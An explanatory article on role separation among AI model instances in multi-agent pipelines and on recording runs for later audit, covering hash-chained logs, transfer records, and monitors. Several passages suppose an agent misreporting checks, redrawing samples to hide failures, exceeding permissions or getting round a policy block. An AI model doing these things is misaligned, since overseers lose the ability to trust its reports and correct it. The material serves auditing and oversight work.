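# Role separation among model instances in multi-agent pipelines and its effect on auditability

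## What is a coordinator that does none of the work, and how does such a pipeline run?

In a multi-agent pipeline, several running copies of an AI model each handle part of a larger job and pass on their results. In some pipelines, one copy, the coordinator, splits the job, instructs the other copies, keeps the records and arranges checks of their results, but writes no part of the product. Most published examples come from programming, though developers use similar pipelines to review contracts and reconcile invoices.

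### Models, instances and harnesses

The model in these systems is a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, which is the text currently in its window. Fifty instances may run on the same model, but none has access to another's context unless someone copies it across.

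On its own, a model only produces text. A tool is a function that outside software carries out at the model's request, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. An agent is an instance that uses tools in a loop. It requests an action, the result goes into its context, and it requests another until it stops. The ordinary software that runs this loop is the harness. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, a product announcement from April 2026, lists the harness's functions as including deciding when to call tools, managing context and recovering from errors. The harness also limits what an instance can do, because an instance can use only the tools the harness offers. For example, according to Microsoft's *Understand AI agents*, the planning agent in Microsoft's code editor has only read-only tools while it prepares a plan, and once the user approves the plan, a different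 agent can implement it.

Role separation in an agent pipeline means that no single instance may plan, produce and approve the same piece of work. The rule comes from accounting, where separation of duties requires more than one person to complete a transaction, so that whoever carries out a payment cannot also approve it. Examples include cheques that need two signatures and the maker-checker procedure in banks, where one employee enters a transaction and another confirms it. The rule is meant to prevent fraud and mistakes, but it requires extra labour. The analogy is loose in one respect, because two bookkeepers have different experience and different things to lose, whereas two instances of one model are the same program running on different text.

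The coordinator, which vendors usually call the orchestrator or the lead, splits the task, assigns the parts, keeps the record and orders checks. Workers produce the parts. Each worker gets a written instruction, called a brief, instead of the full task. A checker judges a worker's output without editing it. The run record consists of the saved briefs, actions, outputs, checks and decisions, along with their order.

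### One job from start to finish

Suppose a medical research group has 500 reports of clinical trials and wants a table with one row per report. Each row should give the drug, the dose, the number of patients randomised, the main outcome, the size of the effect and the page where that figure appears. The group gives the request to a pipeline. The pipeline's coordinator can write specifications, briefs and log entries and start other instances, but it cannot open the reports or write to the table.

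The coordinator begins by writing a specification, `spec.md`. It cannot look at the reports, so it first sends a worker to read five of them and describe how they present their results. The specification then defines each column and settles awkward cases. The patient count, for example, means patients randomised at the start, which differs from the number analysed at the end if people drop out. If a report lacks a figure, the worker enters "not reported" instead of estimating. The file also contains the acceptance test, in which a checker will compare 50 random rows with the reports, and the group will tolerate 3 wrong rows in 100. The coordinator writes this test before planning the parts of the work. Luan (2026) argues in *How Missions Work*, an account of a system that the company Factory sells, that a coordinator would otherwise shape the test to fit its plan.

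Next the coordinator writes ten briefs, each covering 50 reports. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides, recommends four fields for a brief: objective, output, tools and boundaries, with a budget and a stopping rule among the boundaries. The third brief might look like this:

```
brief-03.md                                        to: worker-03
objective:   Extract one row per report from reports 101-150.
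output:      rows-03.csv (50 rows) and receipt-03.json
             Columns: drug; dose; number of patients; main outcome;
             effect size with confidence interval; page
tools:       read reports 101-150; write the two output files
boundaries:  Do not estimate missing figures. Do not open other reports.
             List unreadable files and carry on. Stop after 50 rows.
```

Each worker starts with a fresh context, reads its brief and its reports, and returns a file of rows and a receipt, which is a short structured file that a program can check. The sample receipt in the UT Austin slides has fields for status, the claim, the evidence, the commands run, open questions and the location of the finished work. Worker 3's receipt would list the status as complete, with 50 rows written, no unreadable files and no open questions. If a receipt or a row is missing, a program can reject the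 delivery before anyone pays to have the work checked.

The check covers five rows drawn at random from each batch. The checker, a fresh instance, receives those 50 rows, the specification and the matching reports, but not the workers' transcripts. For each row, it returns a verdict and the page that supports the verdict. Suppose 46 rows pass and 4 fail. Three of the failures are from batch 3, and in all three the worker entered the number of patients analysed instead of the number randomised, which the specification requires. The fourth, row 377, has a misplaced decimal point.

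Three failures in five rows suggest a systematic cause, and the record shows one. When the coordinator copied the columns into brief 3, it shortened "patients randomised" to "number of patients", and worker 3 then picked the wrong count. The UT Austin slides advise passing the original file between instances because source links, qualifiers and open questions are the first things to disappear in a summary of a summary.

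The coordinator does not correct the rows. It orders a new worker to redo all of batch 3, this time from `spec.md` itself, and to redo row 377. A second checker looks at ten of the new batch 3 rows and at row 377, and all eleven pass. That leaves the nine other batches. One failure in 45 checked rows suggests that a few more errors sit among the 405 rows that nobody checked. The coordinator accepts them because one in 45 is under the group's tolerance, which is thin evidence, and it logs both the decision and the reason. A small program joins the ten files into the final table. An extract from the log:

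```
no.  time   by            entry
01   09:00  user          request received; full text in request.txt
04   09:40  coordinator   spec.md written, acceptance test included
07   09:52  coordinator   brief-03 sent to worker-03
19   11:31  worker-03     rows-03.csv and receipt-03.json returned
26   12:10  coordinator   draw-1: 5 rows per batch, sent to checker-1
27   13:02  checker-1     verdicts-1.csv: 46 pass, 4 fail
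28   13:08  coordinator   repair ordered: batch 3, row 377; cause: brief-03
30   14:20  worker-11     rows-03b.csv and row-377b.csv returned
32   14:55  checker-2     verdicts-2.csv: 11 pass, 0 fail
33   15:00  coordinator   other batches accepted: 1 error in 45, limit 3%
34   15:04  program       ten files joined into table.csv, 500 rows
35   15:06  coordinator   signoff.md written
```

The last file, `signoff.md`, lists the version of the specification, the files that went into the table, how many rows were checked and how many failed, the repairs, and any report that no worker could read. How far an outsider could rely on these records depends on more than which files exist, for instance on who could alter the log.

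The example resembles arrangements that vendors already document. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* gives a sample instruction for reviewing contracts with one agent per contract and a second agent that reviews every contract for what the first one missed. Work that fails the review is redone and reviewed again, and any contract that an agent could not read is listed as not covered. This design checks every item, rather than the one row in ten checked in the trial job.

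### The same job with the roles combined

A single agent could take the same request and work through all five hundred reports, writing a row for each, but its reading and reasoning would accumulate in one context. Hightower (2026), in *Claude Managed Agents X*, describes this for an agent that reconciles 400 invoices, where one context window fills up with every invoice, ledger lookup and discrepancy. Eventually the harness has to summarise or drop the earlier material.

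The single agent would have had no brief to write, so it would have avoided garbling the specification that worker 3 received. But if it had misread the patient count at the start, it might well have repeated the error in all 500 rows, and a request to check 50 of them would have gone to the same instance, whose context already contained the misreading and the reasons for it. Its record would have been one long transcript that mixed planning, extraction and approval.

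Most vendors describe a pattern between the single agent and the pure coordinator, in which the coordinator delegates the work and then composes the result. Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024), a worked example for programmers, describes a central model that hands subtasks to workers and "synthesizes their combined results". In the sample code, the coordinator reads a request for a product description, proposes two or three approaches, and sends each to a worker together with the original task. The program then returns the texts side by side without combining them. Anthropic suggests having a model merge them as a possible extension, so whether the coordinator stays out of the writing depends on what the programmer adds at the end.

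Other products include the last step, synthesis, from the start. GitHub's *Agents and Subagents* describes a command, `/fleet`, that breaks an objective into parts, launches several agents in the background and synthesises the final result. Hightower's coordinator splits the invoices into batches, sends each batch to an inexpensive worker, passes flagged items to a more capable reviewer, and synthesises everything into one report. The reviewer sees only the flagged items, so a discrepancy that a worker overlooks ends up in the report unless the coordinator notices it while writing.

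Some designs reverse this pattern, and the main agent does the work with help from other instances. Microsoft's *Use subagents in Visual Studio Code* describes a helper that may only read and search. It returns file paths, an explanation and unanswered questions, and leaves implementation to the main agent. Anthropic's platform also offers an "advisor", a model at least as capable as the main agent, which the main agent can consult as it works. In both cases the instance that holds the overall plan also carries it out, so delegation alone does not separate the roles.

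### Merging and rewriting

Joining ten files end to end doesn't change their contents. A program can do it, and anyone can repeat the operation and compare the results. Merging is harder when it requires a choice. Suppose two of the 500 reports turn out to describe the same trial, one after six months and one after two years, and the group wants only one row for it. If the coordinator picks which row to keep, it has written part of the table, even though it entered no figures. The spot check came before that choice, so nobody reviews it unless the pipeline has another check after the merge.

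A coordinator that rewrites a faulty cell has defined the column, produced the cell and signed for it, a combination that the accounting rule forbids. Rewriting is tempting because it saves steps. The checker's verdict on row 377 already contains the right figure and the page, so the coordinator could type it in at once, whereas a repair through a worker takes another brief, run and check. In Factory's system, neither the coordinator nor the checkers take this shortcut. Luan explains that checkers report faults to the coordinator, which turns them into new assignments for workers.

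Written reports are harder to assemble than tables. Making an argument from ten sets of findings requires selecting, weighing and phrasing them, which is much of the work and more than a program does by placing them one after another. A pipeline that keeps the roles separate has to give the ten files to another worker with its own brief, then have a checker compare the draft with the files.

One workable test is whether the product contains a value, sentence or omission that came from the coordinator and that no other instance judged. A coordinator can pass this test and still influence the whole product. For example, the coordinator decided to count patients randomised when it wrote the specification, and that decision affects all 500 rows, far more than any one worker does. "None of the work" therefore means only that the coordinator writes no part of the output.

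### Systems that keep the coordinator out of production

Roo Code's *Boomerang Tasks* documents the coding assistant's Orchestrator mode, which could not read or write files, run commands or call outside services. The restriction was meant to keep file contents from filling the coordinator's context and distracting it from managing the workflow, not to make the pipeline easier to audit. The coordinator sent out each subtask with written instructions that had to include all the necessary context, define the scope, forbid work outside it, and request a summary at the end. Only that summary came back. By default, the user approved the creation and completion of every subtask. Users could also edit the configuration to give the coordinator its reading tools back. According to *Kilo Code Review 2026* (2026), Roo Code announced earlier that year that it was shutting down.

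Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has "agent teams", in which a lead instance starts others and shares a task list with them. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, February 2026) described a "delegate mode" that limited the lead to starting, messaging and stopping teammates and managing tasks. This addressed the common problem of the lead getting distracted and writing code itself. In *Enable Team Mode in Claude Code*, Spence ran the same prompt with and without delegate mode. With it on, the teammates inherited the lead's limits and could not read files or run commands, so they did no work. The default mode succeeded the first time. This is one user's test, but it shows that a coordination-only rule needs a harness that can give each role different permissions. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* still notes that the lead sometimes starts implementing, and suggests that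 the user tell the lead to wait for its teammates.

Factory's product, Missions, divides the coordinator's job further. The coordinator questions the user until the requirements are clear and writes a checklist of testable behaviours. One entry, for example, requires that a user with valid credentials can log in and reach the dashboard, with a screenshot and a network response as evidence. The coordinator then splits the work into features and groups these into milestones. An ordinary program takes over the scheduling, starting a new worker for each feature and checkers at the end of each milestone. One kind of checker reads the worker's code and transcript, while the other uses the finished software as a customer would, without looking at the code.

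Luan gives figures for one run, which built a clone of the chat program Slack in 16.5 hours. Coordination was a small part of the run. It took 2.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for implementation and 37.2% for checking, and the coordinator and its 12 helpers accounted for 13 of the 185 agent runs. None of the six milestones passed at the first attempt. The checkers raised 81 issues, 65 of them blocking, and the coordinator ordered 21 repair features on top of the original 40. This is a single run that the vendor chose to publish, and its figures do not show whether the repairs reflect careful checking or weak first drafts.

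The most detailed account from a user is a developer's. James Chambers, in *Orchestrated Builds*, describes how he released a major feature at the company Boords in 14 rounds and roughly 125 commits (saved sets of code changes) without writing the implementation. He uses three tiers:

| Tier | Model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive he runs | Plans, writes briefs, makes design decisions, judges quality, publishes the code |
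| Round managers, one per phase or round of polish | GPT-5.6 Sol, in the background | Explore the code, cut the round into chunks, get them built, review them, commit |
| Implementer | GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex | Writes the code from exact file paths and existing examples |

The middle tier keeps the coordinator free during a round, so Chambers can prepare the next brief. A manager also retains the context of its round, so faults found in review go back to the instance that made each choice and still has the reasons for it.

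Each of the three sizes of work has its own layer of review. The manager reviews each chunk, and Codex gives it one further read-only review. Before anything leaves the machine, the coordinator runs a fresh read-only review of all the round's changes, which checks for a list of likely faults and ends in a verdict of SHIP or FIX. Chambers also reruns the affected tests rather than rely on a report that they all pass. After publication, Greptile, a review tool from a different vendor, reviews the accumulated changes as a whole. Any fault it finds that the earlier layers missed goes onto the list of likely faults for the next round.

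Chambers reports that the second layer caught serious faults in nearly all 14 rounds. Reviews of single chunks kept missing bugs that arose when chunks were sound individually but did not fit together. This is good evidence for reviewing the whole but weaker evidence for dividing the work, since some of those bugs existed only because the round was split into chunks. Chambers had no single-agent run for comparison. The separation is also incomplete. A round manager plans its chunks, reviews them and deals with the findings before it commits, and a single small fix bypasses both the managers and the review gate. Early on, Chambers kept starting managers for one-line changes, which was slower every time.

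At least one vendor has given up the dedicated coordinator. Kilo Code, another coding assistant, had an orchestrator with limited tool access that started and coordinated tasks. Kilo's *Using Agents* now marks it as deprecated because agents with full tool access can start subagents themselves. Kilo tells users who miss the old mode to pick the agent that suits the task and let it delegate when that helps. Kilo's reasoning seems sound for delegation, but a separate coordinator also ensures that the instance approving the work did not do it.

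### The case for separation, in outline

Vendors and developers mostly justify keeping the coordinator out of the work by the effect on its context. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues that tokens in the coordinator's context compete for attention, so a helper's main value lies in what it keeps out of that context. Luan argues that an agent's context only grows, that each new step depends on everything already there, and that models tend to fit all of it into a coherent whole. Material that is irrelevant to the next step or points away from it therefore makes that step worse. The mechanism is plausible, but these writers support it with experience, not measurements. Garg calls his work exploratory and bases it on one incident. Osmani's estimate that a single agent gets "maybe 60%" of the way through a complex job before its context degrades is a rule of thumb.

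A clean context also has a drawback, because a coordinator that receives only summaries cannot tell when one is wrong. Roo Code's sample instructions made the worker's summary the source of truth about what that worker had completed. The trial job avoided this problem by having a checker read the reports themselves.

Independent judgment is the argument closest to the accounting rule. Luan holds that an agent that has built something judges it worse than a fresh reviewer does, since its earlier reasoning inclines it to confirm what it did. The UT Austin slides make the same point about self-review and add a condition: a second agent that sees the same story and does the same work has almost no chance of an independent find. They turn this into a rule for when a review is worth having:

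$$P(\text{independent find}) \times \text{cost of a miss} > \text{cost of the review}$$

If a fresh checker has a 20% chance of catching an error that would cost $500, its review is worth up to $100. A checker that only rereads the builder's explanation may have a 1% chance, which makes its review worth at most $5. A fresh context raises the chance of catching an error by removing the builder's reasoning. It doesn't help with errors that come from the model itself, which every instance may share, so Chambers wants one reviewer from another vendor.

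Supporters also point to visible handoffs. A coordinator that cannot do the work has to write down its plan, which a single instance doing the whole job could keep in its own context. In the trial job, this meant that brief 3 was a file someone could compare with the specification. The harness can also help show which agent did what. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* describes an assistant whose coordinator checks whether a question is in scope and passes it to specialist agents. Microsoft's platform gives hosted agents their own identities, and agents built on its libraries emit traces by default.

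However, handoffs can serve as evidence only if records of them are kept. Claude Code's agent teams exchange messages through mailbox files, which the software deletes along with the team's directory when the session ends, though session transcripts remain for a period that the user can set. When a teammate submits a plan, Claude Code approves it in the lead's session as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. A log entry that reads "plan approved" would therefore be accurate, but it would not show that the lead had evaluated the plan.

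The remaining argument for separate roles is that the model in each one can be replaced. Chambers assigns models to judgment, implementation and outside opinion, and expects to change the models as new ones appear while keeping the structure. Luan similarly says that model choice becomes a decision about each role. Anthropic lists cost control among the benefits of subagents, because a user can route a task to a faster and cheaper model. All three describe changing a model within the same surrounding software, which is different from replacing that software. In Anthropic's managed service, for example, a coordinator's list of predefined workers consists of identifiers and version numbers that refer to agents stored on Anthropic's platform. Chambers instead shares his workflow as prose, and invites readers to give the article to their own coding agent and have it build a version for the tools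 they use.

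## What must be recorded for someone to audit a run later?

Suppose that a year after the trial job, an outside statistician finds several wrong patient counts in the finished table. She has the table, the folder of briefs and the log, and she wants to know what happened, whether any instance broke the group's rules and who was responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with its rules and assign responsibility if it did not. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing the run from that evidence.

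They write the result of an audit as a verdict with five slots:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action in question, $c$ is its context, $\nu$ is the finding (comply or violate), $r$ is the responsible component or chain of components, and $\sigma$ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each element needs its own kind of evidence, so there are five dimensions with two measures each.

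| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; average share of the needed fields that it holds for each of them |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record covers; number of steps, or amount of time, in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
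| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person who made the request; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Strength of protection on a four-level scale; time needed to verify it |

Actions need two measures because a log can mention every action and still lack the details needed to reconstruct most of them. Entry 07 of the trial log, for example, reads "09:52, coordinator, brief-03 sent to worker-03". If all ten briefs have an entry like this, the first measure, the share of actions logged, is 10 out of 10. But to reconstruct a handoff, an auditor might need five fields: the time, the sender, the recipient, the exact text of the brief and the version of the specification behind it. The entry has only the first three, plus a file name, so the second measure, the share of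 needed fields recorded, is 3/5, or 0.6.

A log can also omit whole phases of a run. Suppose the coordinator had drawn a sample of 50 rows, seen twelve failures, discarded the sample and drawn another with four failures, and that only the second draw was logged. The statistician would see an ordinary check. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's first email and a person then approves a reworded version. If the first attempt is missing from the log, an auditor cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent got round the policy. Nian and colleagues use two measures, one for the number of gaps and one for their size, because a record that covers 90% of the phases may lack one step or a thousand. Neither measure helps an auditor who has only the log, where a phase that never took place looks the same as one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers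 at the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open.

Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if seven of the ten measures reach thresholds that the operator sets in advance. The other three (delay, chain length and verification time) describe how burdensome the audit will be. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so a vendor's claim that its pipeline is auditable means little until the vendor also states the thresholds and the rules it had in mind.

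### What separate roles supply

Separating the roles helps most with attributing responsibility. In the trial job only worker 3 could write `rows-03.csv`, so the permissions alone identify the file's producer. When a single agent does the whole job, the chain from the research group to the agent to the table is short and easy to recover, but it ends at the same instance for every row and every decision. Separation identifies the responsible instance more precisely, but it also lengthens the chain, and each extra link needs its own entry. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records an agent's call to an outside service but not the fact that another agent had delegated the task. A pipeline with a coordinator produces many such delegation links.

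Lifecycle coverage also improves a little, because the start and end of each instance mark boundaries between phases. Briefs and receipts improve action recoverability at the handoffs. The record includes what a worker does between handoffs, such as which pages it opened before it settled on a figure, only if the harness logs it, and a harness could log the same details for a single agent. Role separation also makes it possible to check rules that would make no sense with only one instance, such as "No instance approves its own rows." To check that rule, an auditor needs a record of who produced and who approved every row.

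Separating roles does not improve evidence integrity, because even with honest workers and a careful checker, someone could still edit the log after the run. Separation can even weaken integrity if the coordinator keeps the log, since many of the entries concern the coordinator's own decisions.

### One missing field

Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes for rules that a program can check: comply, violate and undecidable ($\bot$). A rule is undecidable if even one field needed to decide it is missing from the record of every step that could have supplied it, however many events the log contains.

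Suppose that in the trial job, the coordinator noticed at 10:15 that brief 3 asked for the "number of patients" and corrected the file to "patients randomised". Worker 3 had received its brief at 09:52, and its rows give the number of patients analysed. The folder now holds the corrected file. Workers must follow the definitions in their briefs. If worker 3 used the original, it complied, because "number of patients" can reasonably mean patients analysed. If the harness sent it the corrected version before it began extracting, it broke the rule. The log contains only "brief-03 sent to worker-03", so an auditor cannot tell which happened. More entries about which pages the worker opened would not help, but a field identifying the version of the brief it received would settle the question.

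The proof takes only a few lines because a rule counts as decidable only when the record holds all the fields it requires, and Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep. It still matters a lot in practice, because whoever designs the log format before a run also decides which questions an auditor can answer afterward, usually without knowing what those questions will be.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study in which researchers replayed logs of existing agent runs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. It caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

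### Hash chains

A complete record must also stay unaltered, and the usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The same text always gives the same string, changing one character gives a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same string.

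Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, builds a ledger on this function for decisions such as appeals against an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. Each entry gets a hash that depends on the entry before it:

$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$$

The sign $\|$ means joining two strings end to end, $c_i$ is the content of entry $i$ in a fixed format, and $h_0$ is a constant that everyone knows. In the trial log, the procedure would run as follows:

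1. The program takes $h_{26}$, the hash stored with entry 26, and joins to it the text of entry 27: "13:02, checker-1, verdicts-1.csv: 46 pass, 4 fail".
2. It hashes the result and stores the output beside entry 27 as $h_{27}$.
3. Entry 28, the repair order, gets a hash made from $h_{27}$ and its own text, and so on up to $h_{35}$ for the sign-off.
4. An auditor starts from $h_0$, repeats the whole calculation and compares each result with the stored hash.

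If somebody later changes "4 fail" to "0 fail", the recalculated $h_{27}$ no longer matches the stored one. Replacing the stored $h_{27}$ as well moves the mismatch to entry 28. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two also causes a mismatch. Seck's software includes a check that reports whether the chain is intact and, if not, the first broken link. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the operator's software can redo the calculation, but needs the right starting constant. Seck's formula starts from 64 zeros, while the code in the same paper starts from a short phrase.

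A forger who controls the whole file can recalculate every hash from entry 27 to entry 35 in well under a second, and the new chain will be consistent. Cutting off the last few entries also leaves a valid chain. The protection therefore depends on someone else holding a recent hash. If the harness had emailed $h_{35}$ to the research group at 15:06, no later rewriting of the log could reproduce it. Shah and Kathrotia describe the Agent Flight Recorder, a system that can post such hashes to a public ledger at intervals. In tests on synthetic data, it detected edits, deletions, reordering and forked copies.

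Nian and colleagues rank the protection of log entries on four levels. At level 0, anyone can alter entries unnoticed. At level 1, the store accepts only additions. At level 2, the entries form a hash chain, and at level 3, a digital signature lets a third party verify them without trusting the original system. Moving a log to a higher level adds protection only from then on. For example, a signature added in June to a log from March shows only that nobody has changed the log since June.

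No level protects against an entry that was false when it was written. If the checker had found ten failures and the coordinator wrote "4 fail", the function would still hash the false sentence, and the chain would prove only that nobody had changed it since. The chain also doesn't cover the contents of files. Entry 07 contains only the name `brief-03.md`, so someone can replace the file without changing any hash. Adding the file's own hash to the entry closes this gap and supplies the missing field from the disputed brief, because the auditor can then test which version matches.

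In Seck's design, the software also records a coordinator model's choice of next step, and its stated reason, in the ledger before that step runs. The model therefore cannot invent the reason after seeing the result, though the stated reason may still not be what actually produced the choice. The software fixes some steps itself, such as always sending a finished draft to a step that looks for objections. Seck tested the whole design on 11 insurance appeals, where it decided 91% correctly against 55% and 45% for two simpler agents, and reports that all its errors went to human review before taking effect. The test did not examine whether an outsider could audit a decision from the ledger.

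### The harness's log and the coordinator's account

A chain preserves whatever someone puts into it, so it matters who writes each entry. The trial job leaves two kinds of account, the coordinator's own summary (`signoff.md`) and the harness log, which is a by-product of running the job. When the coordinator sends a brief, the software that delivers the text also stores a copy or a hash of it, with the time from the software's own clock.

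Shah and Kathrotia have harness code write every record because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The log goes to a store that no agent can modify. A coordinator could misreport without intending to deceive. By the end of a long run, the harness may have compacted the coordinator's earlier context, replacing old material with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark on which compaction methods preserved on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. A coordinator that writes its report from such a context could omit a rule because the rule is no longer there.

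The harness cannot record reasons. Its log can show that the coordinator accepted nine batches at 15:00, but only the coordinator's own entry gives the tolerance as the reason. An auditor needs the harness log to establish what happened and when, and the coordinator's account for its stated reasons, which she can compare with the logged events. If the coordinator reports that it read the verdicts before accepting the batches, the harness log will show whether it opened the file.

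An auditor cannot rely on text inside the work to establish where that text came from. In the replay study, a single planted line claiming a trustworthy source made a simple check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by ignoring such claims and matching each tool result to the request that had produced it, a match that only the harness can make reliably.

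All this depends on a harness that has not been compromised and an operator who cannot rewrite the store. Shah and Kathrotia assume both, and their attacker can plant text in web pages and files but cannot touch the harness. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that wants to diagnose its own failures. But when a customer or regulator audits that company, the operator may be the party with something to hide, and only a hash or signature held outside the company helps. Even under these assumptions, actions through channels that the harness does not log and floods of junk events remain unsolved problems.

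### What passes between instances

Most logging tools record the model's prompts and its tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia argue that many failures occur elsewhere, when the harness moves information from one place to another, and they propose a record for each of eight kinds of transfer:

- observation, when a page or file enters the context;
- context assembly, when the harness loads rules and memories into a prompt;
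- compaction;
- memory write, when the agent stores something for later runs;
- consolidation, when the harness merges stored memories;
- action on the outside world;
- rollback, when the harness restores an earlier state;
- delegation, when one instance passes a task to another.

A transfer can introduce unchecked content, lose information in rewriting, or restore an earlier state incompletely. The record of each transfer holds the time, the previous record's hash, the acting component and its authorisation, hashes of the input and output, labels for the source and sensitivity of each part, and the results of any checks. For brief 3, the delegation record would link the hashes of `spec.md`, the brief, and the returned rows, in that order. The statistician could then trace the wrong count back to the brief without relying on any model's account of the run.

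They also propose an automatic check at delegation that a worker's permissions are a subset of those of the instance that delegated to it. This is a sensible way to stop workers from gaining extra permissions through delegation, but it conflicts with using a pure coordinator. In the trial job, worker 3 may open the reports and the coordinator may not, so the check would reject every brief. Spence's test of delegate mode in Claude Code failed for the same reason. A pipeline with separate roles would have to compare each worker's permissions with what the user granted to that role.

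Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 scripted runs, half of them harmless and half with one of six kinds of planted fault, including workers that exceeded their permissions. Ordinary tracing based on OpenTelemetry, a widely used logging standard, detected 23.3% of the faults and raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless runs. A log of tool calls alone detected 16.7% and the full transfer records detected 98.3%, both without false alarms. Detection with the full records fell to 91.7% when Shah and Kathrotia used only checks that need no model, because simple text matching missed constraints that had disappeared in a paraphrase. The slip from "patients randomised" to "number of patients" is that kind of fault. When they removed the links between inputs and outputs, the share of failures they could trace to the right step dropped from 98.3% to 48.3%.

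These figures show that the fields carry the information they should. They are weak evidence of how often the method would succeed in practice, because the same people designed the records and chose the faults, and most of the faults occur at the boundaries that the records cover. Shah and Kathrotia have not yet tested live pipelines. The overhead figures are more directly useful. Writing a record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 for compaction. An average record took up 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte of records. The full texts are stored separately and take up additional space.

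### Who owes which piece of work

Even a complete list of events does not directly tell an auditor what remained undone at a given moment. In the trial job, was anyone responsible for row 377 between the failed check at 13:02 and the repaired file at 14:20? Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, design a record for such questions, called iCORE. It has three parts:

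$$X = (G, Q, \Pi)$$

$G$ is a graph of actions, the files and messages they produced, and which action used which file. $Q$ is a graph of the work, in which each piece has an assignee and one of eight statuses: open, ready, blocked, closed, submitted, accepted, rejected or invalid. $\Pi$ links every change in $Q$ to the action that caused it and to evidence that passes a declared test. Row 377 would go from submitted to rejected, with the checker's verdict as evidence. A repair item assigned to worker 11 would then open, and its status would become accepted only when the second verdict arrived. The coordinator could not quietly drop a difficult report from the list, because the report would remain an open obligation until someone supplied valid evidence for excluding it, such as an unreadable file.

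An auditor can use the record to judge whether every claim about the work has a finite chain of evidence behind it, and whether another available agent would have suited a piece of work better by more than a set margin. Each judgment gets a score between 0 and 1, and the quality of the process is the average of the two scores.

Zhang and colleagues ran 882 episodes of small artificial tasks with three agents each. They gave monitoring programs different parts of the record from the same runs and scored how well each program found the defects, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. In the episodes without a language model, a monitor that saw only the events scored 0.81 on unsupported work and 0 on poor assignments. A monitor that saw only the list of work scored 0 on unsupported work and 1 on poor assignments. With all three parts of the record, a monitor scored 1 on both. That perfect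 result is nearly automatic because the full record also defines what counts as a defect. The zeros are more informative because they show that neither an event log nor a task list can replace the other.

A second comparison separates recording from acting on the record. The table gives the average share of required work that was correct at the end.

| | Scripted agents | Language model |
|---|---|---|
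| No monitoring | 0.638 | 0.356 |
| Full record, no feedback to the agents | 0.638 | 0.356 |
| Full record, with diagnoses and repairs | 0.789 | 0.667 |

Keeping the record did not affect the work. The gain came from returning diagnoses to the agents and rejecting repairs that lowered the quality score. These steps added about 17% to the running time with the language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. That model is tiny by current standards, and it only chose from a list of prepared actions rather than solving the tasks itself, so the improvement may not carry over to stronger models doing open-ended work.

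A record that links claims to evidence is only as reliable as the checks that accept the evidence. In one test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the check that accepts evidence with a faulty one, which let a wrong result through 65% of the time. The quality score of the process hardly changed, from 0.818 to 0.812, but the share of correct work fell from 1.000 to 0.704. Every claim was still linked to its evidence, but the evidence was bad.

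### Current practice and the cost of improving it

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three different kinds of measurements. For the first, a program checked the source code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, for security weaknesses without running it. The program reported 617 findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without validating it. Nian and colleagues reason that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure logging, and a tool can carry out a dangerous command and still record it accurately. The count is also uncertain, because only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned another project, OpenClaw, automatic sorting marked 615 of the 680 raw findings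 as probable false alarms.

The second measurement, which is the most useful of the three, concerns delay. Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools, examines each request before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive requests, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per request, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A run with 2,000 tool calls would lose about 17 seconds, which is negligible when each model reply takes between 1 and 30 seconds. Aegis also blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. Its records cover four of the five dimensions well, but not responsibility, because they identify the instance that made a request without the full chain of delegation behind it, which is what an auditor most needs in a pipeline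 with a coordinator.

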